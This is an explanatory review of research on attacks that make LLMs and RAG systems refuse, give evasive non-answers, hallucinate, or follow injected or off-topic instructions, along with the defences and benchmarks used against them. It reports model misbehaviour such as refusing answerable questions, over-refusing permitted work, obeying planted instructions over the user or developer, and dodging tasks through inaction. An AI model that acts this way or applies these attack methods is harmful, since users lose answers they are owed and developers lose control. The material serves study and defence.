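Shafran and colleagues found that the blocker's content caused the refusals. They checked this because a blocker takes the place of an ordinary document, and the missing information alone could have made the system fail.

GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each response answered the question, alongside a search for the phrase "I don't know", because the refusals were too varied for simpler methods. When asked how many seasons a television series had, Llama-2-7B wrote a long, apologetic reply saying that the documents didn't give the number. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning scored this refusal 0.78 against the original answer and only 0.34 against the refusal the attack was designed to produce.

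Each blocker worked for one question and mainly for one model. The software never retrieved it for any other test question. The blockers jammed at most 19% of questions on other small models and at most 13% on eight larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also ran the search directly against three commercial models, with ten questions for each, and jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. Ten questions per model are too few to estimate a rate.

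An ordinary prompt injection, telling the model to decline, needed no search and sometimes did better. It jammed up to 90% of questions on the Llama-2 models. Its success depended heavily on the stated reason for declining. In one setting, Mistral declined 49% of questions when the reason was a lack of information, and only 6% when it was safety.

The searched documents are easy to detect because their average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. Rephrasing the user's question cut the jamming rate to between 2% and 16%, but the system then did not answer some questions that it had answered in their original wording.

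Defences against prompt injection gave mixed results in a test with 20 questions. StruQ made the searched documents more effective in eight of nine comparisons. With Mistral, for instance, the jamming rate for the safety refusal rose from 25% to 65%. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in data, and these documents contain no instructions. SecAlign protected the models, lowering the rate to between 5% and 20%, but in Li and colleagues' tests it was one of the defences that led models to skip the second question.

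The most easily jammed model, Llama-2-7B, was also rated the most trustworthy of three similar-sized models in a published safety ranking. Shafran and colleagues suggest that training a model to avoid unsafe answers makes it easier to make the model refuse harmless requests too. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it.

### Answers that avoid the question

A system can also fail to answer without refusing. Suppose someone asks a retrieval system when the swimming pool reopens, and the collection includes the pool's notice.

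| Kind of response | Example | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The closure ends on 14 March. | 4.0–5.0 |
| Refusal | I don't have enough information to answer that. | 1.0–1.9 |
| Soft failure | The pool is closed for heating repairs, and members can use Northfield in the meantime. Accounts differ on how long the work will take, and schedules like this often change, so it is best to check with the staff. | 2.0–3.5 |

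The last response looks helpful and might contain nothing false, but it doesn't tell the user the date. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) defines a soft failure as a fluent response that engages with the topic by giving relevant background but evades the substance by burying any conclusion under invented doubts or competing possibilities.

The Answer Utility Score rates how useful a response is on a scale from 1 to 5. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, assigns the score based on whether the response resolves the question, how specific its facts are, and how much of it is useful information rather than padding. Responses that give relevant background but lack precision or omit critical details score from 3.6 to 3.9 and count as neither soft failures nor refusals.

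The DEJA attack adds one document per question. A language model writes and revises the document until the system's response scores close to 3.0. During testing, the software retrieved an extra document so that the planted one wouldn't push out a useful one. The tests used general questions from Natural Questions, financial questions from FiQA, and questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts. Each cell gives the soft-failure rate, followed by the rate of open refusals.

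| Model | Natural Questions | FiQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.3% / 1.0% | 98.5% / 0% | 79.9% / 13.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 88.2% / 1.9% | 97.8% / 0% | 82.1% / 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.8% / 0% | 94.4% / 0% | 82.1% / 4.5% |

The abstract's claim of soft failures above 79% and refusals below 15% is accurate for these three models, but they all date from 2023. Results for newer small models vary more. Llama-3-8B had soft-failure rates of 79% to 100%, while Qwen3-4B's were 77% on FiQA, 53% on Natural Questions and 41% on HotpotQA.

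The samples are also small. The team started with 100 questions per dataset and dropped those where the system's normal answer scored below 4.0. This left 67 to 95 questions for each experiment in the table, so one question can change a rate by more than one percentage point.

An attack that optimises for a judge's score may exploit the judge's mistakes. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had four graduate students score 50 responses per dataset. The students' soft-failure rates were within three points of those from the judge, GPT-4.1 mini. When four language models judged the same setting, the rate varied from 81% to 91%. The exact figure therefore depends on the judge, but the rate was high with all four models.

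DEJA doesn't always cause more failures than a simpler attack. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, a document with explicit instructions to be evasive caused soft failures on 16% of questions and open refusals on 79%, or about 95% in total. DEJA caused failures on about 94% of questions, but most of them looked like answers.

The model is less clearly at fault here than when it refuses. If a retrieved document includes a claim that sources disagree, there is some reason to mention it. But the other documents still contain the answer, so a good response would give it and note the doubt.

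DEJA's documents transfer to commercial models much better than blockers do. Documents written for Llama-2-7B caused soft failures on 71% of questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 67% with GPT-4.1 mini and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The maximum for blockers was 13%, though the two studies measure different failures, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

These planted documents are also harder to filter out. On Natural Questions, perplexity separated them from ordinary documents barely better than chance. Rephrasing the questions lowered the soft-failure rate only from 97% to 91% in one setting, and retrieving more documents didn't help. A standard refusal classifier found almost no refusals in the responses, so measuring only the refusal rate would have missed nearly all of the soft failures.

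## How do adversarial inputs lead models to give invented answers?

Adversarial text can also lead a model to give confident but wrong answers. Researchers have caused this by rewording questions without changing their meaning and by adding a made-up detail to a prompt. However, some of the highest published hallucination rates include replies in which the model only said that it couldn't answer.

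### One question, with and without a passage

Suppose a user asks when the swimming pool's closure ends. If the prompt includes the notice and the model replies "21 March", the reply is an intrinsic hallucination because the notice gives a different date. Without the notice, the model almost certainly has no source for the date, since a local pool's notice is unlikely to be in its training data. Any date it gives is then an extrinsic hallucination, meaning that the training data doesn't support it. The correct reply would be "I don't know".

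Both definitions depend on whether a source supports the answer, not on whether the answer is true. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) give an example in which a deliberately false passage describes a cancer of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. The model's answer, that the cancer is transmissible, is correct but contradicts the passage, so they count it as an intrinsic hallucination.

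### Searching for a rewording that produces a wrong answer

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, tested questions without a passage. They treated the search for a harmful rewording as a constrained optimisation problem, in which a program maximises one quantity while keeping to fixed conditions:

maximise ln(probability of a chosen wrong answer, given the rewritten question)

on condition that the rewritten question is equivalent to the original and coherent

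The questions are multiple-choice, and the program targets the wrong option that the tested model rates most likely. One language model rewrites the question. The program keeps a rewrite only if it makes that option more likely and a stronger language model judges that the question still means the same thing. Suppose the wrong option has a probability of 2% with the original wording, 5% with one rewrite, and 40% with another that slightly changes the question's meaning. The program discards the second rewrite and continues from the first. It can try up to 270 rewrites of each question, and it needs the tested model's token probabilities but not its weights. It doesn't check separately for coherence, because the team assumes that a language model's rewrites will read naturally.

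The tests used 347 MMLU questions for which all seven target models rated the correct answer most likely. Five were open models from the Qwen and Llama families, and the other two were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano. An attempt succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that an LLM judge classed as false or as misrepresenting the question. Each question got 30 attempts and counted as a success if any of them succeeded. The table compares SECA with GCG and with 30 attempts using the original wording, for the three models tested with all three methods.

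| Model | Original wording | SECA | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 0.6% |

Failure rates are high even with the original wording, because a model gets 30 attempts at each question and a single failure counts. Llama-3.2-3B failed at least once on 52% of clinical questions in their original wording, but its failure rate for a single attempt was about 4%. SECA's effect is therefore better measured by the increase over the original wording, which is 18 to 32 points for these three models. The commercial models and the stronger open ones failed on fewer than 10% of the original questions in most subjects, and SECA raised this by at least 20 points in most of them. It had less effect in subjects that mainly test recall, such as law and philosophy.

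GCG did worse than no attack. It starts by adding gibberish to the question, which made the wrong answer so much less likely that the search never brought its probability back to the original level. Beating GCG is therefore weak evidence that SECA is effective.

By the team's measure, none of SECA's rewrites changed the meaning of the question, while 96% to 98% of GCG's did. But SECA was bound to score perfectly, because the model that measured equivalence had already filtered its rewrites. Two people who checked a sample rejected 23% and 32% of the rewrites that this model had accepted. Some of SECA's gain may therefore come from rewrites that changed the question.

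The prompt format may also have helped the attack, because every prompt ended in a way that led the model to name an option before explaining it. In one published example, the original question asks for the value of p in 24 = 2p, and the rewrite describes the equation in words. The model chose 8, then justified it by writing 24/2 = 12/2 = 6/1 = 8. That line contains the correct answer, 12, and a model that did the calculation first might have given that answer. Liang and colleagues leave tests on reasoning models to future work.

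### Rewording the question while the evidence stays the same

Sharma and colleagues adapted SECA and four other attacks to retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker can change only the user's question. The model always receives the same passage, so any change in the answer must come from how the model handles the question, not from a failure to find the right document.

A rewritten question counts as equivalent only if each question entails the other, so that anyone who can answer one can answer both. Someone who knows which dates the pool is closed also knows when the closure ends, but the reverse isn't true, so the questions aren't equivalent. This test is stricter than similarity. "When does the closure end?" and "When does the pool reopen?" look nearly the same, but if the pool reopens the morning after the closure ends, the answers are different dates, such as 14 and 15 March.

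In a small experiment with two models, the team gave GCG a looser limit based on a numerical measure of similarity. GCG then seemed to succeed on nearly every question, but the stricter entailment check rejected at least about 85% of those apparent successes.

One LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, decides whether the questions are equivalent and whether each answer is faithful to the passage. Clean accuracy is the share of original questions that the model answers faithfully. The attack success rate is the restricted kind, based only on those questions, and a failure counts only if the rewrite is equivalent. Adversarial accuracy covers every question:

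adversarial accuracy = equivalent rewrites answered faithfully ÷ all questions

Unlike the attack success rate, this formula penalizes the model when a rewrite fails the equivalence check, even though the attack is at fault.

The team tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and five models through commercial services. The questions came from three datasets: ANAH-v2, which covers general topics; FailSafeQA, which uses long financial filings; and FaithEval, which uses deliberately false passages. Accuracy fell most on FaithEval, and the table shows the commercial models' results on that dataset under the version of SECA that uses only the models' replies. The two loss columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

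| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Loss in points | Performance drop rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 92% | 38% | 54 | 59% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 22% | 50 | 69% | 70.3% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82% | 36% | 46 | 56% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 84% | 42% | 42 | 50% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86% | 48% | 38 | 44% | 46.7% |

The abstract reports a loss of "up to 50% for GPT-5-mini". This is a loss of 50 percentage points, or 69% in relative terms. GPT-5-chat lost more points on the same questions (54), as did MiniMax M2.1 on the financial ones (52). Rewrites that failed the equivalence check explain little of GPT-5-mini's loss, because a success rate of 70.3% on the 72% of questions the model first answered faithfully already accounts for about 51 points.

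The sample of questions for commercial models was probably smaller than the paper states. The caption for those results lists 100 examples, but every accuracy is a multiple of 2%, as expected with 50. With 50 questions, chance could shift GPT-5-mini's measured drop in accuracy by about 15 points in either direction.

On the two datasets with ordinary passages, the same attack lowered GPT-5-mini's scores by 22 and 24 points. The other commercial models lost 10 to 26 points, except for MiniMax M2.1, which lost 40 and 52. These results are a better guide to ordinary use than those from FaithEval, where a model must answer from a false passage instead of from what it learned in training.

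Sharma and colleagues say their attacks establish a lower bound on how faithful models are. Strictly, a search for attacks gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find more failures.

### When "unable to answer" counts as a hallucination

Three of the attacks on open models (GCG, SECA and AutoDAN, which swaps words for synonyms) search for wording that makes the reply "Unable to answer" more likely. That reply is an abstention rather than an invented answer. Under the judge's instructions, a reply that the passage lacks enough information can be a good answer.

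In practice, the scoring counts abstentions as hallucinations. The paper prints nine successful attacks, and in four of them the model replied only that it was unable to answer from the passages. Two of these replies came from commercial models under an attack that isn't designed to produce that phrase. The wording was identical each time, so it probably came from the models' instructions.

A language model also labelled the successful attacks by type of failure, and one attack could have several labels or none. The table gives the shares labelled as abstentions and as unsupported or fabricated content. The average success rates and median perplexities come from the published results for each model and dataset.

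| Attack | Average success rate | Median perplexity | Abstention | Fabricated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open models** | | | | |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 233 | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| GCG | 11% | 695 | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| PAIR | 21% | 73 | 44.3% | 8.5% |
| SECA | 34% | 99 | 56.4% | 5.9% |
| SRA | 47% | 61 | 33.2% | 8.9% |
| **Commercial models** | | | | |
| PAIR | 27% | – | 23.4% | 19.6% |
| SECA | 35% | – | 22.7% | 10.7% |

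PAIR and SECA both use a language model to rewrite the whole question, while SRA adds a few tokens to the end. The attacks that replace individual words rarely succeed and tend to produce odd-looking questions with high perplexity.

Abstentions are common even under PAIR and SRA, which don't aim for them, so the choice of target phrase can't fully explain them. Fabricated content is much rarer than the paper's title suggests. But models also misread passages or drew faulty conclusions from them, and those errors can produce unsupported answers. Among SECA's successes on commercial models, 28.7% involved faulty reasoning and 10.7% involved a misreading. The percentages for the five labels add up to 80.8%, so at least 19% of these successes had none of the failures the team looked for.

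Abstentions arguably count as unfaithful when the passage contains the answer, because saying the answer is missing misrepresents the passage. But they affect users differently from invented answers. Someone who asks for a company's share count and gets no answer can look it up in the filing, while someone who gets an invented number may use it. The attacks that cause these abstentions resemble Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents, which also made models say that information was missing.

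If abstentions made up the same share of GPT-5-mini's failures on FaithEval as they did for SECA on commercial models overall, excluding them would still leave a loss of about 39 of the 50 points. This estimate is rough because the paper gives no breakdown for GPT-5-mini.

### Is a question with three extra tokens still the same question?

SRA keeps the original question and adds at most three tokens. Sharma and colleagues treat the modified question as equivalent to the original because the extra tokens add no information. A human reader would probably take them for a typo.

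A stray token can still suggest a different format. In one example, the token was a single letter of the kind that begins a list of answer options. Llama-3.2-1B had answered the original question correctly, but with the letter added, it wrote out four options that the user had not supplied and chose a wrong one. The model continued the text as if it were an exam paper, although the user was asking the same question. Failures to follow the task made up 27.1% of SRA's successes, a larger share than for any other attack.

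SRA's 47% is therefore closer to a result for triggers than for rewording. Sharma and colleagues also say it isn't strictly comparable with the other attacks. They ran SRA only on the open models, so it doesn't affect the GPT-5-mini result.

Full rewrites can change the question more than a stray token does. In the Tasmanian devil example, the judge accepted a rewrite as equivalent even though it changed the question from how best to describe a disease to how to classify an organism that spreads by contact. In a check of 150 examples, two people agreed with 82% and 89% of the judge's decisions that a rewrite was equivalent, and with 75% and 87% of its decisions that a reply was a hallucination. If the two kinds of error were independent, roughly 60% to 80% of the reported successes would have both an equivalent rewrite and a hallucinated reply. The true share could be lower for PAIR and for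 SECA on commercial models, because those searches select rewrites by the judge's own scores and may therefore favor rewrites that it misjudges.

### False details in the prompt

A user can also cause an invented answer by including something false in the question. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested this in 2025 with fictional patient cases. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, each case included one made-up medical term, such as the name of a disease, symptom or test. The team ran the cases once as written and once with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

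Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives the main results of a study that tested six models on 300 cases written by physicians. A reply counted as a hallucination if the model endorsed the false detail in the case, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It didn't count if the model expressed doubt, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out.

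Without the caution, hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82.7% and averaged 66%. The caution reduced the average by a third, to 44%, though one of the researchers described this as cutting the errors nearly in half. GPT-4o, which the article calls the best performer, improved more, from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens less random, made no real difference.

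*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the study as one that does not mimic real-world use, because it relies on deliberately false details. Real records do contain errors, though, including typing mistakes, misheard symptoms and old errors that staff copy into new notes, according to Medical Economics. These errors would usually involve real medical terms, so they may be harder for a model to flag than a disease that doesn't exist.

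What the user asked for determines whether a model that accepts the false detail has failed to follow an instruction. Repeating the detail is an extrinsic hallucination rather than an intrinsic one, because the detail appears in the supplied text but nothing in the training data supports it. On FaithEval, a model passes by accepting a false passage, which is the opposite of what the clinical test requires. A model that became more sceptical of its input could therefore improve on the clinical test and get worse on FaithEval without any change in its ability to follow instructions.

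The caution specifies which behaviour the user wants, so part of its effect may come from making the request clearer. It could also lead a model to treat genuine details as suspect, an error that a hallucination rate doesn't measure.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used a similar method for advice on orthodontics. Of their 100 questions, 45 deliberately name something that doesn't exist, so any substantive elaboration on it is unsupported. They also graded each error by severity, because acting on an invented treatment protocol can do more harm than trusting an invented citation.

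### Do newer versions invent less?

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), an early study of successive model versions, found no steady improvement. The researchers tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA, and later added models from 2024. For each of 5,000 queries, a small model wrote three false answers, and the researchers kept the one least similar to the correct answer. The model under test then had to choose between that answer and the correct one.

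Of the three GPT-3.5 versions, the middle one, from November 2023, did worst on this test and on classification under attack, but it resisted jailbreaks best. This test only measures whether a model can recognise an invented answer, not whether it would invent one. Using the false answer least like the correct one may also have made the task easier.

More direct evidence about newer models comes from *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the clinical test with GPT-5. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a cautionary prompt, the rate fell to 7.67% for GPT-5 and 23% for GPT-4o.

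## When does a model carry out a different task from the one it was given?

A model that invents an answer is still attempting the user's task, but a model can also carry out a different task. Suppose a user asks when the swimming pool's closure ends, and someone has added a line to the notice asking which pool members can use in the meantime. A model that replies "Northfield" has followed the inserted instruction instead of the user's. This can also happen when nobody has attacked the model. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of a quiz question about swimming, and the model answers the question. It has treated the text it should translate as an instruction. Finally, the pool's chatbot might help a customer with algebra homework, as the customer wants, even though the developer's system prompt restricts it to questions about the pool.

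All three replies are off-task output, like the long passages on other subjects that Mistral-7B produced in response to a trigger. They need different tests, because the correct reply is an answer in the first case, a translation in the second and a refusal in the third.

### A second question in the search results

In their 2023 study of prompt injection, Li and colleagues tested whether models answer the user's question or one inserted in a web search result. They took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD and HotpotQA), along with a passage that answered each question. At the end of each passage, they added a second question that the passage also answered. They instructed the model in the system prompt to ignore any instructions in the search results.

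The planted question is harmless, but it makes scoring easy, because the answer shows which question the model responded to. The team summarised this with the instruction discrimination rate:

instruction discrimination rate = Adv ÷ (Adv + Adv′)

Adv is the model's accuracy on the user's question when the planted question is present. Adv′ is the accuracy of the same replies scored against the planted question's answer. A rate of 1 means all the correct answers were to the user's question, and 0 means they were all to the planted one. The table gives invented results for three models, with the performance drop rate for comparison.

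| Model | Clean accuracy | Adv | Adv′ | Instruction discrimination rate | Performance drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0.75 | 25% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 60% | 0.25 | 75% |
| C | 80% | 6% | 2% | 0.75 | 92.5% |

Model C answers almost nothing correctly, yet its discrimination rate is the same as model A's. The model might be refusing or producing gibberish. The discrimination rate only compares correct answers to the original questions with correct answers to the planted ones, so it needs to be read alongside the drop rate. The discrimination rate can also be high because the model tried to answer the planted questions and got them wrong. GPT-4 wrote the planted questions for three of the four datasets, and they may have been harder or easier than the originals.

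Three students sorted the replies to 100 questions by whether the model refused or addressed the user's question, the planted one, both, or neither. Claude 2 and Zephyr-7B tended to answer both questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo occasionally refused. The students' labels gave broadly the same ranking of models as the automatic scores.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 were the most robust of the eight models, followed by the open model Vicuna-33B. General skill at following instructions did not guarantee robustness. Llama-2-70B-chat had the highest listed score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, but was less robust than Vicuna-33B and sometimes less robust than models with 13 billion parameters. Zephyr-7B also scored above Vicuna-33B on AlpacaEval but was the least robust model. However, Alpaca-7B had by far the lowest AlpacaEval score and was also among the least robust, so the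 study doesn't show that the two abilities are unrelated.

The researchers then added a phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. This lowered accuracy most in the three most robust models, and they concluded that models with a better grasp of the prompt may be easier to compromise. That conclusion is shaky because the weakest models were already doing badly without the phrase, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

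### When the input looks like an instruction

In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the translated-quiz problem, which involves no attacker. The problem matters to anyone who uses a model to process large amounts of text, such as a researcher translating a set of mathematics problems.

DIM-Bench combines four tasks (rewriting, proofreading, translation and changing the style) with five kinds of input: science questions, coding requests, mathematics problems, questions that test for social bias, and long passages followed by a question. Each of the 20 combinations has 100 examples. Every prompt labels the instruction and the input separately. In one published example, GPT-4o is told to put a multiple-choice question into a more casual tone, but it replies with one of the options. In another, it is told to proofread a request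 for a JavaScript function, but it writes the function.

GPT-4o also acted as the judge, answering two or three yes/no questions about each reply. For a translation into French, it checked whether the text was in French, whether it was still a multiple-choice question, and whether any options were missing. A reply passed only if it met every criterion. The failure rates below come from the published accuracies, averaged over the four tasks.

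| Model | Mathematics problems | Coding requests | Passages with a question | All five kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 76% | 100% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 36% | 98% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 34% | 97% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | 27% | 81% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 27% | 95% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 33% | 98% | 53% |

Two other checks suggest that the near-total failure on long passages is real, though it looks like a judging error. The researchers read the failed replies and found that most of them answered the question. Most replies were also under 200 tokens, too short to be full translations or rewrites of passages that averaged more than 740. Length made the problem worse. When translating, GPT-4o succeeded on 31% of passages averaging 362 tokens and on 2% of those averaging 3,007.

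The other failure rates are harder to interpret because the study doesn't report how well the models rewrite or translate ordinary text under the same judge. Some of the failures may be mistakes the models would also make on ordinary text. The style changes had the lowest success rate, 30%, and some of those prompts asked for a more concise version, which could lead a model to cut details that the judge checked for.

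Hwang and colleagues tried three clearer prompts on Llama-3.1-70B for the translation task, and they helped only a little. Telling the model to treat any question in the input as text and not solve it raised its average success rate on the four shorter kinds of input from 72% to 74%. On long passages, success rose to 13%, but the paper gives the original rate as 0% in one place and 9% in another, so the gain was either 13 points or 4. Asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference.

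Putting the instruction after the input made performance worse, and cut the success rate for coding requests from 82% to 8%. In the search-result experiment, by contrast, putting the user's question last generally made models more robust. One possible reason is that a request to write code followed by a request to translate reads naturally as two steps of one job.

### Questions outside the agent's job

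Developers often restrict a chat model to one purpose. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to such a restriction. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including one that books medical appointments, and listed what each agent may and may not do. The agents are instructed to refuse off-topic questions, so a helpful answer to one counts as a failure.

Each agent received 50 permitted questions and 3,351 factual questions from MMLU that were outside its job. A language model then disguised every off-topic question to suit each agent. For example, a fractions problem became a request to classify a transaction for a compliance audit.

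In the paper's results, three large open models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-235B and Gemma-3-27B) failed to detect 12.24% of direct off-topic questions on average and answered 82.96% of disguised ones. The introduction says that models fail to detect 12.24% and 70.72% respectively, but both figures come from only those three models, and 70.72 is the increase in percentage points between the two rates. The table gives the rates for the 12 open models in the main English results and for six commercial models.

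| Model | Answered direct off-topic questions | Answered disguised ones | Refused permitted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 12 open models** | 30.3% | 74.2% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.1% | 62.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.4% | 7.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.1% | 22.0% | 0.1% |

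The paper's subtitle, that models enter the wrong chat "Almost Always!", is clearly untrue of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The last column is essential for judging the others. For example, GPT-4o mini rarely entered the wrong chat, but it also refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered.

Lei and colleagues combine both kinds of error in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of permitted questions a model accepts and the share of off-topic questions it refuses. The refusal rate is averaged over direct and disguised questions. A model that refused everything would score zero. GPT-5 accepts 99.05% of permitted questions and refuses 80.87% of off-topic ones, so it scores 89.04%.

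Disguising a question may change whether the agent should refuse it. Automatic checks found that about 99% of the disguised questions kept the original content and had the same answer, but this doesn't establish that the agent should refuse them. A person might reasonably think that a question about classifying a transaction is part of an agent's job if that job includes compliance. Three annotators confirmed that the permitted questions were within each agent's job, but the only checks described for the disguised questions were automatic. The rates for direct questions are therefore more trustworthy.

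Turning on reasoning had inconsistent effects. It cut Qwen-3-32B's refusal rate for direct off-topic questions from 96.5% to 37.9%, but raised that of the similar-sized Qwen-3-30B from 81.9% to 99.5%. Answering one off-topic question also made a model more likely to answer others. In a test with a human resources agent, Llama-3.3-70B refused 99.6% of direct off-topic questions in a fresh conversation, but only 53.0% after it had answered a disguised one.

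Lei and colleagues also tried following the user's message with a reminder to focus on the system prompt. With Llama-3.3-70B, the refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of permitted questions. With Gemma-3-27B, the refusal rate for disguised questions rose from 18.2% to 69.3%, but the share of permitted questions it accepted fell from 73.7% to 37.1%.

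### When the system prompt and the user disagree

In OffTopicEval, the user asks for something the developer has forbidden. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more direct conflict, in which the system prompt and the user give contradictory instructions about the same reply. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five.

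The team combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as those on language, length and capital letters. They ran each combination twice, swapping which constraint came from the system prompt and which from the user, for a total of 1,200 prompts. A program could check every constraint, and no reply could satisfy both constraints in a pair. Each reply therefore met only the system prompt's constraint (R1), only the user's (R2), or neither (R3).

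The table shows how often the models followed a constraint when it was the only one, and how often they followed the system prompt's constraint when the user contradicted it. For the last column, the system prompt also included an instruction to always follow the system prompt's constraint.

| Model | One constraint, no conflict | System prompt obeyed in a conflict | The same, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
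| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

These models could follow the constraints, but when constraints conflicted, they mostly didn't prioritize those in the system prompt. They also seldom mentioned the contradiction. Llama-70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of replies, and Qwen-7B almost never did.

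Geng and colleagues also calculate a priority adherence ratio, R1 ÷ (R1 + R2), which leaves out replies that met neither constraint. A model that chose between the constraints at random would score 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 47.5%, so a constraint gained no advantage from being in the system prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 23.6% and Qwen-7B 14.4%, so they usually followed the user. The figures imply that roughly 60% of Qwen-7B's replies met the user's constraint and 30% met neither.

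This ratio has the same weakness as the instruction discrimination rate. If a model followed the system prompt in 9% of replies, the user in 1% and neither in 90%, its ratio would be 90%.

The wording of a constraint mattered more than its place in the prompt. When the researchers put both constraints in the user's message and attributed one of them to a large majority of experts, GPT-4o mini's ratio in favour of the majority was 77.8%, and Qwen-7B's was 65.8%. Attributing one constraint to a chief executive and the other to an intern had a smaller effect, with ratios in favour of the chief executive of 70.0% for GPT-4o mini and 54.0% for Qwen-7B.

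When a model obeys the user in one of these conflicts, the developer loses out, not the user as in an indirect injection.

### The attacker's success and the user's loss

An agent that resists an injection may still fail to do the user's task. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark, measures these separately. Its agents use tools in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments. Each attacked case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as an unwanted payment. The benchmark has three measures:

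- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose an agent faces 100 attacked cases. In 60 it does only the user's task, in 15 it does both tasks, in 5 it does only the attacker's, and in 20 it does neither. Utility under attack is 60%, counting only the cases where the agent did the user's task and not the attacker's. The attack success rate is 20%, counting every case where it did the attacker's task. A paper that reports only the attack success rate doesn't show the 20 cases where the agent did neither task.

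A model can fail at both the user's task and the attacker's in most cases. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on the easiest of these tasks and reports an attack success rate of only 4.2%, but the model completed just 24.9% of the user's tasks. It therefore did neither task in at least 70.9% of cases. The low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that struggles with multi-step tasks will also struggle with the attacker's.

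A capable agent can look safe because it doesn't act. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default system prompt. The researchers read its transcripts and found that it often postponed financial actions when the user hadn't fully specified the details. They then used a system prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act, so that inaction would not hide its weaknesses.

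Defences can cause the same kind of loss. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, tested several guards on 32 tasks, each with two attacks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks when there was no attack, and 16 of the 64 attacks succeeded. One guard cut the successful attacks to 4, but also cut the completed tasks to 13. If one task in a hundred contained such an attack, then over 10,000 tasks this guard would prevent about 19 successful attacks, but the agent would complete about 3,100 fewer ordinary tasks. That could still be worthwhile if a successful attack were disastrous, but we can't judge that from the attack success rate alone.

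Another guard in the same test did better on both measures, with 2 successful attacks and 22 completed tasks, so security doesn't always reduce task completion this much. A third guard, which looked for fixed patterns in the text, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

The trade-off is worse for a model that already resists most attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro and found that fewer than 10% of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded without a defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero but lowered benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

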